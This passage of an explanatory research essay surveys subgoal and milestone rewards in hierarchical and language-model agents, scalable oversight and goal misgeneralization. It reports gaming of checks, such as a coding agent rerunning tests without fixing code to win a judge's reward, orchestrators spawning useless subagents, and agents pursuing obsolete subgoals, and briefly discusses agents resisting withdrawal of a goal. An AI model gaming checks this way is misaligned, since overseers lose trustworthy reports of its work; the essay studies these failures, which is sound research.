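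In agent terms, this is a manager with cached values and a worker that plans. The robot's actions are flexible, but its choice of goal adapts slowly, so it could keep choosing a useless doorway for some time while finding new routes to it. A tester who saw only the new routes might conclude that the robot pursued the doorway for its own sake. The blocked-doorway test can correct this mistake, because a habit should weaken as the manager learns from more wasted trips, while a leaked pseudo-reward keeps its effect.

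*Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior* (Ballard, Waskom and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens after rewards stop. In each trial, participants saw a field of moving, coloured shapes, and a cue told them to judge its colour, shape or direction of motion. There were 86 participants. For each person, correct answers had an 85% chance of a reward under one of these rules and a 15% chance under the other two. After several hundred trials, the researchers told everyone that there would be no more rewards and gave them 192 more trials.

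After rewards stopped, people remained better at the rule that had earned the most. Their odds of answering correctly were 1.15 times as high as for the other rules, which would raise an accuracy of 74% to about 77%. The ratio had been 1.19 while rewards were available. They also responded 1.7% faster with this rule. But they were no slower to switch away from it than to switch between the other two, even during the rewarded phase. In the unrewarded trials, its presence didn't measurably slow them when they had to use another rule.

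The advantage therefore outlasted the reward without a clear loss of flexibility. Ballard and colleagues told people which rule to use on every trial, so the experiment is more like a test of the worker than of the manager. It shows that practice with reward can lastingly improve how people carry out a command, but not whether they would have kept choosing the formerly rewarded rule if they had been free to choose.

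*Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* comes closer to the test with the useless doorway. Participants learned which actions tended to produce a gold circle and which a black one, while these probabilities slowly changed. They could produce the gold circle in any trial, but benefited from it only when the goal was to gain reward. People tended to persist with the goal of avoiding punishment. This suggests that they were persisting in their choice of goal, because the same actions were available throughout.

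### Running the tests on artificial agents

Recent experiments on artificial agents cover parts of this procedure. Liu and Jing compared trained robots with and without re-choosing, which isolates the stopping rule. Ammoura and colleagues timed recovery after a moved goal, but recovery time alone can't distinguish outdated values from a stopping rule that stops too late. Neither study included routes of equal length with subgoals at different distances, so neither could have detected a small leak this way. It is unclear whether anyone has run all four tests on a single artificial agent.

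The tests should be easier to run on programs than on people. A tester can copy one trained agent into every condition, read the manager's values directly and replace a command partway through a walk. The tester can also build agents with known faults, since a clean result from an ordinary agent means little if the tests can't detect those faults. In one agent, the tester could add a pseudo-reward of 0.1 to the manager's values, which should leave its choice in the shortcut test unchanged but make it prefer the near doorway when the routes are equal. In another, the tester could train the worker on a single doorway, and that agent should fail when the tester replaces its command.

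## Giving subgoal rewards to language-model agents

A robot's subgoals are usually places or positions, but a language-model agent can have any subgoal that can be stated in a sentence. The agent's language model picks an action, such as clicking a link or running a command, and reads the result before picking the next. On long tasks, developers often split the work between a planner (the manager), which writes the subgoals, and an executor (the worker), which carries them out. Many systems also have a checker, usually another language model, because a subgoal such as "find the right repository" can't be checked with a distance formula. Researchers often use the term "milestones" for the subgoals that a checker tracks.

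### Prompted parts and trained parts

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) describes a plan as a list of subgoals, each of which the executor turns into clicks, searches and other actions. A developer can get an existing model to do both the planning and the execution just by writing instructions for it. Wang, Gooding and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro (*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). They tested it on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on websites such as a shop and a map service. At every step, the model compared its history with a checklist of subgoals before choosing an action. Its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%.

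That gain involved no reward and no change to the model's weights, so deleting the checklist also removes the subgoals. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the weights to make rewarded actions more likely. An executor that earned reward for opening a shop's orders page may therefore keep opening that page even when no checklist mentions it.

Developers take this risk because a plan alone may not be enough. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an executor that has a plan but no intermediate rewards has trouble learning the individual subtasks. Writing a single reward function for a long task is also hard for language models, so the method uses them to divide the task into parts and then write rewards for those parts.

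### A web agent rewarded for progress

For their training method, MiRA, Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the subgoals and check which ones each attempt met. The executor was Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model. A third network learned to predict progress from 0 to 1, using training labels that rise evenly from one subgoal to the next. For example, if an attempt meets the first of three subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 4, the label is 1/6 at step 1 and 1/2 at step 3.

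The executor's reward for moving from s to s′ is:

r′ = r + α × [P(s′) − P(s)]

Here r is the task reward (1 for success and 0 otherwise), P is the predicted progress, and α sets the size of the bonus. The executor therefore receives both the task reward and the bonus.

This bonus resembles a potential-based one, except that it omits the discount factor and P does not return to zero at the end of an attempt, so a failed attempt can keep its bonus. Suppose α is 0.5, predicted progress starts at 0, and every success ends with predicted progress at 1. One approach succeeds 60% of the time, and its failures end with predicted progress at 0.9. Another succeeds 65% of the time, and its failures end with predicted progress at 0.

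| Approach | Task reward alone | With the progress bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Failures look nearly complete | 0.60 | 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 1.08 |
| Failures make no progress | 0.65 | 0.65 × 1.5 = 0.975 |

The bonus makes the less successful approach look better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that practical methods like theirs give up the strict guarantee, but they also say that the bonus doesn't bias the agent away from the task. They keep it out of the main value network, which learns only from final success, but it still enters the executor's update. That update makes a click more likely if it raises predicted progress, even when it doesn't change the chance of success.

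They also removed parts of the method one at a time, with three training runs for each version:

| Version | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Imitation of example attempts only | About 31% |
| MiRA without the progress reward | About 35% |
| MiRA with a different rule for updating the executor | About 33% |
| Full MiRA | 43.0% |

The progress reward thus added about 8 percentage points, or 13 of the 165 tasks. The rule for updating the executor mattered at least as much. Imitation produced about two thirds of the paper's headline rise from 6.4% to 43.0%, before reinforcement learning began.

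Wang and colleagues also checked how well meeting the subgoals matched success, using attempts by an agent trained with MiRA. Of the attempts that met every subgoal, 21% failed the task. About 40% of the successful attempts missed at least one subgoal, often because the agent found another route. The fraction of subgoals met was more informative, since it ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 84% of the time.

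Training also changed how the agent failed. It got stuck partway in about 21% of attempts, compared with 33% after imitation alone, but it stopped with a wrong result more often, in about 31% of attempts. Wang and colleagues saw the same increase in all the agents they trained, which makes it less likely that this agent had learned to collect milestones and then quit. They attribute the increase to the reward for successful endings and to a final judge that often checked only whether the agent had reached the right page.

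The trained executor chooses actions based on the overall instruction, the current page and its own history. It does not take the current subgoal as an input, so changing the subgoal does not redirect it. If it has learned to open an unnecessary page, the developer has to retrain it or add to the instruction that it should skip that page.

### Checking milestones against results

A step can appear in every successful attempt without contributing to any of them. For example, most shoppers pass through the home page, including those who buy the wrong product. *MileGPO* (2026) takes its milestones from successful attempts. To adjust the credit, it gives more weight to milestones with stronger evidence from final rewards and compares attempts that branch from the same state to identify which branch made progress. In its experiments on household and shopping tasks, discovering milestones without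 these corrections could add noise to the credit.

An executor can also satisfy a checker without doing the work. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that earns reward for repeatedly fixing and retesting its code. The agent can rerun the same test without fixing anything, and the language model that judges the attempt may accept this. The paper adds fixed rules to detect patterns such as repeated commands and commands that do nothing. Each action gets −1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so an agent can't earn reward just by following the rules. The rules cover only patterns that someone anticipated.

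### Rewarding the planner for finished subtasks

The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, took a different approach at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their planner, called an orchestrator, divides a task among subagents that work at the same time. Reinforcement learning trains only the orchestrator, while the subagents stay frozen. The team did this because a wrong final answer doesn't show which subagent made a mistake, and training both levels together can be unstable. The orchestrator's reward is:

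r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it tended to settle into doing everything with one agent. This term alone would encourage it to create subagents with nothing useful to do, which the Kimi Team call spurious parallelism, so the middle term rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents finish. The last term is the task reward.

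Here the manager, not the worker, gets the reward for a finished subtask, so it has an incentive to assign easy subtasks, like the garden door in the cup-fetching example. The Kimi Team reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training so that the final policy is optimized for the task reward. Enough further training can correct needless delegation that lowers the task score, but it has less effect on delegation that is wasteful but doesn't lower the score.

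A time limit addresses some of that waste. For each stage of the work, the team count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and three subagents take 4, 6 and 10 steps, the count is 11. Splitting the longest job would reduce the count, but adding a fourth subagent with a trivial job would not.

On broad searches, the system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its accuracy score (F1) rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. This comparison measures the whole system, so it doesn't show what the two extra rewards contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

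*SwarmBench* (2026), a later comparison of orchestrators, found that Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time while running fewer. This is consistent with Kimi K2.5 having a lasting tendency to delegate too much, but the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

### Planning with task reward alone

A planner can be trained without milestone rewards. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model for both levels. At each step, the model writes whether to keep or switch its subgoal, then the subgoal, then an action. It learns all three decisions from the task reward.

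The agent learns when to switch subgoals much as in the option-critic, so it becomes more likely to switch where a new subgoal is worth more than the current one. The executor's last action under a subgoal gets credit for the value of the state where the next subgoal begins. This serves the same purpose as the corrected pseudo-rewards in Dietterich's two-room example.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded on 97.4% of household tasks in the text environment ALFWorld, compared with 90.8% for the best earlier method. On the shopping tasks of WebShop, the rates were 83.3% and 75.2%. The agent switched subgoals often early in training and later kept each one for several steps. Peng and colleagues didn't test a version with milestone rewards, so it is unclear whether these would have helped or hurt. A follow-up, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction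 for Language Model Agents* (2026), keeps the same training method but treats unstable subgoal segments as an unsolved problem.

### Writing rewards at two levels

A language model can also write the reward function for an agent that isn't a language model. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, used GPT-4o to turn instructions about how to do a task into reward code. Their method writes one extra reward for each level:

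- worker's reward = subgoal pseudo-reward + extra reward for (state, current subtask, action)
- manager's reward = task reward during the subtask + extra reward for (previous subtask, state, next subtask)

They compared this with a flat reward, which depends only on the state and the action. Both versions trained agents with two levels, so the comparison concerns how the reward is written. GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards for each setting. The table shows the share of policies that followed the instruction about order perfectly, counting only policies that completed the task:

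| Domain | Instruction about order | Flat reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Deliver all supplies of one type before starting another | 12.50% | 76.92% |
| iTHOR, a simulated home | Alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 87.50% |
| Kitchen | Chop the salad ingredients in a given order | 10.00% | 92.86% |

In the first two domains, the flat reward couldn't express the instruction because the state doesn't record what the agent delivered last. GPT-4o often made up a variable for the last delivery, which made the code fail, or guessed the delivery from clues such as the agent's location. A designer could fix this by adding the previous subtask to the state.

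In Kitchen, a flat reward can express the chopping order, but its code has to determine from coordinates whether the agent is chopping an onion, while the two-level reward can refer directly to the subtask "chop onion". The percentages correspond to 1 of 10 flat policies and 13 of 14 two-level policies, so the difference is large but the samples are small. Counting all 24 candidates of each type, including those with broken code or failed tasks, the success rates would be about 4% and 54%. A model newer than GPT-4o might write the complicated flat code correctly more often.

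Another instruction in iTHOR was to avoid a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. The flat code applied the penalty only when the agent picked up or put down the egg, so the agent received no penalty during the walk. Agents with this reward scored −35.2 on avoiding the stool, worse than agents with no instruction (−23.4). Agents with the two-level reward scored −3.8.

Qian and colleagues also asked 30 people, 15 for each of two domains, to watch videos and rate from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the instructions. The viewers didn't know which method had produced each agent. For the chopping order, the average ratings were 4.47 for two-level rewards and 1.70 for flat ones. For delivering one type of supply at a time, they were 4.76 and 2.42. The two methods received similar ratings for avoiding hazardous zones in Rescue World, because an agent's state shows whether it is carrying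 supplies.

The extra rewards are meant to affect the manager's choices, since the user wants a certain order even if it earns no task reward. To ensure that agents still perform the task, the method discards workers that complete too few subgoals and full agents that earn too little task reward. This removes agents that fail outright, but an agent can pass the threshold and still give up some task reward to follow the instruction.

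### Supervising work that is too long to read

People also use hierarchies to make supervision easier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested that an agent could delegate to subagents and reward them for completing their parts, so that people would need to give feedback less often. Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising an AI system when people can't check all of its work.

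Yan and Lipton (2024) model human oversight mathematically in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, a manager makes H_h choices, each of which starts a subtask of H_l steps, and people can judge only work no longer than the larger of H_h and H_l. For example, if an essay has 10 arguments of 100 words each, a reader can reliably judge one argument or the outline, but not all 1,000 words.

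The reader gives each step an ordinary reward between 0 and 1. The worker also gets a bonus κ if its subtask ends exactly in the goal state that the manager chose:

worker's reward at each step = ordinary reward + κ if this is the last step and the goal is reached

They set the bonus κ to at least 2 × H_h × H_l, which is 2,000 for the essay, where ordinary rewards can total at most 1,000. A bonus this large makes the worker prioritize the goal so strongly that it would give up 20 points of ordinary reward to raise its chance of reaching the goal by one percentage point.

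Unlike the large bonus in Sutton and colleagues' grid, the bonus κ gives the worker no reason to incur penalties to reach the goal sooner, because each subtask has a fixed length and there is no discounting. Among policies certain to reach the goal, the one that earns the most ordinary reward is still the best. The manager's reward excludes κ and counts only the ordinary reward from each subtask.

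If workers almost always end where they should, the manager can plan as if every subgoal succeeds. Yan and Lipton prove that the losses from imperfect workers then add up across subtasks instead of multiplying. People only need to score the short subtasks, and with a standard learning algorithm, the average loss per attempt shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K attempts, so four times as many attempts halve it.

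The proof assumes that the worker can reach every goal with certainty, that readers judge short pieces accurately, and that the value of the whole is the sum of its steps' scores. It also compares the agent only with the best hierarchical policy for the given set of goals. If the outline contains ten irrelevant arguments, the agent may learn to write them well and still produce a bad essay. The algorithm can find the best of several candidate sets of goals, but someone has to include a good set among them.

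Supervision becomes harder if people only compare two pieces of work and say which is better. Comparing two versions of one argument doesn't show whether that argument is more valuable than a different one, so people may also have to compare outlines. They can do this in two ways:

- They can judge each outline by how well the current workers would carry it out. This gives unbiased feedback, but people have to keep track of the workers' abilities.
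- They can imagine that the workers carry out each outline perfectly. This is easier but introduces a bias. To halve the part of the error bound that depends on low-level comparisons, the designer needs 16 times as many of them, compared with 4 times as many under the first method.

For both methods, the proof also assumes that people can follow an instruction to give enough weight to reaching the goal.

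### Choices that keep a milestone tied to the task

The wording of a milestone determines how easily an agent can meet it and still fail the task. "Open the orders page" does not specify which order the user needs. "Find the order that contains the blue lamp" is closer to the task, but the checker has to read the page. A developer can test the wording before training by collecting attempts that meet the milestone and counting how many fail the task. This count will change as the agent learns, so the developer should repeat the test during training, especially on attempts with high milestone rewards.

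How the developer rewards milestones also matters. Suppose success earns 1 and each of four milestones earns 0.2, which the agent keeps even if it fails the task. An agent that always meets the milestones but succeeds one time in ten earns 0.9 on average, while an agent that skips them and succeeds half the time earns 0.5. If the developer rewarded milestones only when the task succeeds, the first agent would average 0.18 and the second would still average 0.5, but the executor would learn nothing from attempts that nearly succeeded. Using progress as a true potential, with a value of zero at every ending, gives feedback during the attempt and removes the bonus if the attempt fails.

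Another option is to phase out the subgoal bonus and then continue training on task reward. This later training should include tasks where the usual milestones are unnecessary, because otherwise it won't teach the executor to skip them. Training the executor with varied subgoals as an input also lets a planner withdraw those subgoals.

The shortcut test for robots can be adapted directly to language-model agents. The developer can put the order number on the home page, freeze the trained executor and see whether it still opens the orders page. It might do so just to confirm the number, so the developer should also try a version where opening the page uses up the last allowed step. In that version, an executor that has read the number and still opens the page fails the task in order to reach the milestone. Running the same test on a copy trained without milestone rewards would show whether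 those rewards caused the behaviour.

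## What this shows about agents trained without subgoal rewards

Every worker described so far pursues its subgoal because a designer rewarded it for doing so. Many trained agents have no manager, no worker and no pseudo-reward. It is tempting to treat the built hierarchies as a warning about these agents too: if a worker can keep walking to a useless door, an ordinary agent might also come to pursue some means as an end. That inference combines three claims:

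- A part of an agent can pursue a subgoal whether or not it serves the task.
- Training on task reward alone can produce such a part.
- Such a part can then steer the whole agent.

Hierarchical agents built with subgoal rewards show that an agent can contain a part that is rewarded only for pursuing its subgoal. A feudal worker, for example, earns reward only for obeying its manager. These agents give almost no evidence about whether task reward alone would produce such a part, because the designer added the pseudo-reward. A subgoal reward may or may not steer the whole agent. In MAXQ-Q, the manager compares subtasks by task reward and can stop calling a useless one. But Marklund and colleagues show that a small reward for a means, placed in the main reward, can make the worst policy look best.

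### How ordinary agents differ

In an agent built with a hierarchy, the worker takes its subgoal as an explicit input, which a program can overwrite. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, for example, writes the worker as a policy π(a | s, g), which picks action a from state s and subgoal g. An ordinary agent's network has no input reserved for a subgoal. If the network represents a subgoal, researchers have to find it among the internal activations before they can change it, which makes an ordinary agent harder to correct in this respect.

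Workers also have short horizons. In the same paper, a subgoal counts as controllable only if the worker reaches it with high probability before a fixed time limit. A worker's return often stops when its subtask ends, so the worker gains nothing by protecting the subgoal from later changes. An ordinary agent's return covers the whole task, and a subgoal that it overvalues could affect its choices throughout.

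Two other differences make persistent subgoals less likely in ordinary agents. First, task reward trains the same network that pursues the subgoal, so wasted trips count against the behaviour that caused them. In a well-designed hierarchy, the manager learns from task reward, but the worker's pseudo-reward keeps it from learning that the trips are wasted. Second, an ordinary agent gets no reward for the subgoal itself. On the small grid, only the worker with a pseudo-reward kept valuing cell 3 after the exit stopped giving a reward.

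That protection requires continued learning. If the developer freezes the network after training, an outdated value can last as long as the agent is in use, even though no reward supports it.

### Do instrumental goals come with limits?

One argument for optimism is that an instrumental goal comes with constraints that nobody has to list. Suppose a robot's only task is to make tea, and it needs a cup from a shelf. Breaking the kettle on the way to the cup would stop it from making tea, so it has a reason to avoid that. It would have no such reason if its only task were to get the cup.

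The constraints grow when several robots share a kitchen and don't know what they will have to make tomorrow. Each has a reason to leave supplies for the others, put tools where the others can find them and behave predictably. This resembles corrigibility, an AI system's property of not obstructing people who want to correct it. A bolder version of the argument is that a designer could perhaps leave out the terminal goal and give the agent only goals of this limited kind. Many different tasks need the same resources, so an agent that avoided spoiling them would rarely get in anyone's way.

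A worker that receives no information about the rest of the plan is a hard case for this argument. If it earns reward only for holding the cup and the shortest route knocks over the kettle, it takes that route, just as the robot arm knocked over the glass. More practice won't teach it to avoid the kettle, because its return doesn't depend on whether the tea gets made.

A defender of the optimistic argument can reply that it doesn't apply here, because the cup is a terminal goal for this worker, whatever the designer intended. That seems right, but it narrows the conclusion. The constraints hold where an agent chooses each step by its effect on the whole task, and a step can be useful to the task without being chosen that way. The reply therefore leaves open whether ordinary training produces agents that choose this way, which the optimistic argument was meant to establish.

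A more formal way to think about subgoals is to separate what changes quickly from what changes slowly. A robot can change its position within a room quickly but changes rooms slowly. Each way of moving about a room settles into a stable pattern in which the robot spends a certain share of its time at each spot, and so has a certain chance of leaving by each door. A higher level can treat these patterns as its actions and pick the one that helps most. An agent built this way needs no separate proof that its subgoals are aligned with the task, because it selects each pattern only for its effect on the level above. This is an efficient way to solve problems with that structure, but a trained network may do something else.

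Another problem with dropping the terminal goal is that a means gets its value from some reward it leads to, so with no reward anywhere, nothing is more worth protecting than anything else. A designer would have to specify whose tasks the kettle and the cups are useful for, and how much each task counts when two people want the last cup, and those weights would largely serve as a terminal goal.

### Means that later skills depend on

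The distinction between instrumental and terminal goals may be less sharp than these arguments assume. *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused* compares goals with genes. Later genes had to be compatible with those that evolved earlier. Evolution could in principle replace the early genes, but hardly without breaking what depends on them. The post suggests that human values develop similarly: strategies for achieving early values become fixed and give rise to further strategies.

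For a robot, the early strategy might be to start every trip from the kitchen door. If it then learns fifty routes that begin there, it would have to relearn all fifty to stop using the door, even where a direct route would be shorter. A subgoal might persist this way without any reward of its own. So far this idea rests on an analogy with evolution, and gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights together, which may make an early strategy easier to replace than it is in evolution.

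On another view, the difference depends on how closely one part of an agent manages another. A worker acts as an instrument if its manager can interrupt it at every step, but it has more independence under call-and-return execution, even with the same reward. This view fits the earlier results on interruption, and it suggests asking which part of the agent can stop a subgoal as well as where the subgoal's value came from.

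### Why a learner has to value subproblems

There is a stronger case that ordinary training produces stored values for subgoals. If the cup-fetching robot finds the kitchen locked, it needs some estimate of how much having the key would help to decide whether to look for one. To get better at such decisions, it has to update that estimate from experience. A capable agent that keeps learning would therefore learn to assign value to useful subproblems, including abstract ones such as "find someone who knows this building".

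A correct value function also gives value to useful steps that earn no reward themselves, such as entering cell 3, so valuing such a step doesn't mean the agent has the wrong goal. Not every capable agent has to update its value function during use. A network trained on enough variety might learn to adapt through its memory, as language models do when they pick up a new task from examples in a prompt.

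A more serious worry is that values can be accurate on average but badly wrong in rare cases. Suppose reaching the kitchen door is worth 20 in 99% of training situations and 0 in the remaining 1%, where the kitchen is empty. A network that always estimates 19.8 has an average error of only about 0.4, but its error when the kitchen is empty is 19.8. An agent that plans by simulating the whole trip could notice that there is no cup in the kitchen, but an agent that relies on the cached value would go to the door anyway.

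Valuing subproblems can therefore lead to decoupling in an ordinary agent, but the effect is weaker than that of pseudo-reward. The agent pursues the subgoal only until it learns better, plans far enough ahead, or reaches the subgoal and moves on.

### Planned steps inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers have recently looked for subgoals inside trained networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of the environment to plan with. Its network runs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

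Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given only the board. Their predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, which gave it more time to compute.

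To test whether these representations affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They then edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Edited layer | Agent's own route | Agent's own route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
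|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent therefore represents intermediate steps and uses them to act. The experiment didn't measure a value for any step, and it gives no evidence that the agent holds on to steps that have become useless. In several examples, the agent abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked, or reassigned a box to a different target.

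Sokoban also rewards some intermediate steps, so it is not a clean case of training without subgoal rewards. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, list the rewards for a closely related agent: +10 for solving a level, +1 for each box placed on a target, −1 for each box removed and −0.1 per step. Bush and colleagues used a similar training set-up. The penalty for removing a box stops the agent from accumulating reward by placing the same box repeatedly. No reward is tied to a particular square or push along the way, so the planned routes did arise without pseudo-reward.

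### Something like a value for each step

Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent stores its plan in a readable form. Of the 96 channels in the network's memory, 59 represent paths, and a high activation in one of these at a given square means that the agent plans to push the box in a particular direction from there. When the researchers erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

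The network extends paths forward from boxes and backward from targets. If a path hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and weakens the earlier steps. When two paths compete, the one with the higher activation suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to action values, but the match isn't exact because the activations don't reflect the penalty of 0.1 per step. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects a box with a target first. The researchers were able to exploit this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

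Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent has learned an internal objective that differs from its training reward, and they call the difference benign. Of these results, this one is the closest to a stored value for a subgoal. But the network computes the activations from the current board and revises them as it changes, so they are unlike a lasting preference for one square. The comparison to action values is also an interpretation, and another reader might describe the mechanism as a search procedure with an imperfect rule for choosing the shortest path.

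### Subgoals in a network that predicts actions

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) used no rewards in the first stage of training. They trained networks to predict the next action and observation in recordings of expert agents, which contained no rewards or subgoal labels. The agents visited coloured places in a set order, moving on a grid in one environment and controlling a simulated four-legged robot in the other.

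On the grid, linear probes could still identify where the expert was heading, and their predictions became more confident as the expert moved. The researchers then trained a small controller for each subgoal, this time using labels. Each controller altered the activations in the middle of the network. Switching on the controllers in the right order made the network complete longer sequences than any it had trained on.

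Another network, the metacontroller, learned to produce such controllers without labels. It switched controllers almost exactly when the subgoal changed, but only if the researchers had first frozen the action-predicting network. When they trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. This suggests that predicting actions had already organised the action-predicting network around subgoals.

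Reinforcement learning with these controllers then solved new tasks that gave a single reward at the end. Ordinary fine-tuning failed because randomly varying single actions produced a success only about once in a million attempts.

These networks represent subgoals, but the subgoals belonged to the experts in the recordings. A network that predicts where someone else is going needs to represent that person's destination. This stage had no reward, so the network had no return to estimate, and the experiment doesn't test whether it would pursue a subgoal that was no longer useful. It could still learn to do so by imitation. If the experts had often walked to an empty room, a network trained to predict them would have learned to do the same.

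### Keys with nothing left to open

The clearest evidence that agents can keep pursuing a subgoal after it stops being useful comes from their behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes where each key opens one chest, and rewarded it only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

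The agent loses time collecting extra keys. Suppose a maze has 10 keys and 3 chests, and the agent already holds 3 keys. If it fetches the other 7 first, at 5 steps each, it opens the chests 35 steps late. With γ = 0.99, that delay reduces the chests' discounted value by about 30%.

Training had given the agent little reason to behave differently. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the true goal with a proxy goal that rewards keys as well as chests. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to nearly the same behaviour. In mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, they lead to different behaviour because the proxy favours long detours.

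*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar case, in which an agent can pick up shields for protection from monsters. After training on episodes of 25 steps, the agent collected more shields and fewer apples in long episodes than an agent trained on episodes of 200 steps. Training on 100 steps fixed the problem, because the agent then encountered situations with no monsters left. Varied training can therefore teach an agent when a means has stopped being useful, and a permanent pseudo-reward would work against that learning.

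These experiments show that task reward alone can produce a subgoal that an agent pursues too far, but they don't show how the agent represents it. A stored value for keys would explain the behaviour, but so would a learned rule of going to the nearest key. In another game, CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that estimates value had learned different substitute goals. So a researcher who found a high value for keys would still have to check that it affected what the agent did.

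Language models can show a milder version of this. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in small mazes written out as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

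They also gave the model two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, much like the equal-routes test for robots. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without the key, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association when the prompt sets a different goal. The key would then be a learned cue rather than a subgoal the model chose for the task. Some detours may also be mistakes. In mazes without keys, they decoded the model's internal map, and on average 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate.

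### Could one subgoal steer the whole agent?

Even without pseudo-reward, the key-collecting agent spent nearly all its effort for a time on collecting keys, which were only a means to opening chests. It then ran out of keys and went on to the chests. A subgoal that the agent could repeat forever would be more dangerous. If a frozen network overvalued stepping into a doorway, the agent might step in and out indefinitely, because no further learning would correct the error. None of these experiments tested for that, or for whether an agent would act to stop someone from withdrawing its subgoal.

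It is not obvious that a capable agent needs one fixed top-level goal that all its other goals serve. Fears of a takeover often assume that it does, so that a strongly pursued subgoal might become that goal. But an agent could instead have many strongly pursued subgoals and switch between them as its situation changed, just as a worker with a universal value function switches goals as soon as its input changes.

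An agent trained without subgoal rewards would still need a way to settle conflicts between subgoals, for instance when the nearest key lies in one direction and the last chest in the other. In a built hierarchy, the manager does this by comparing task reward, and a designer can read its values. In an ordinary network, training also produces the rule for settling conflicts, and that rule can be wrong in situations that training didn't cover. Langosco and colleagues' agent could both find keys and open chests, but it prioritized keys even when it already had enough.
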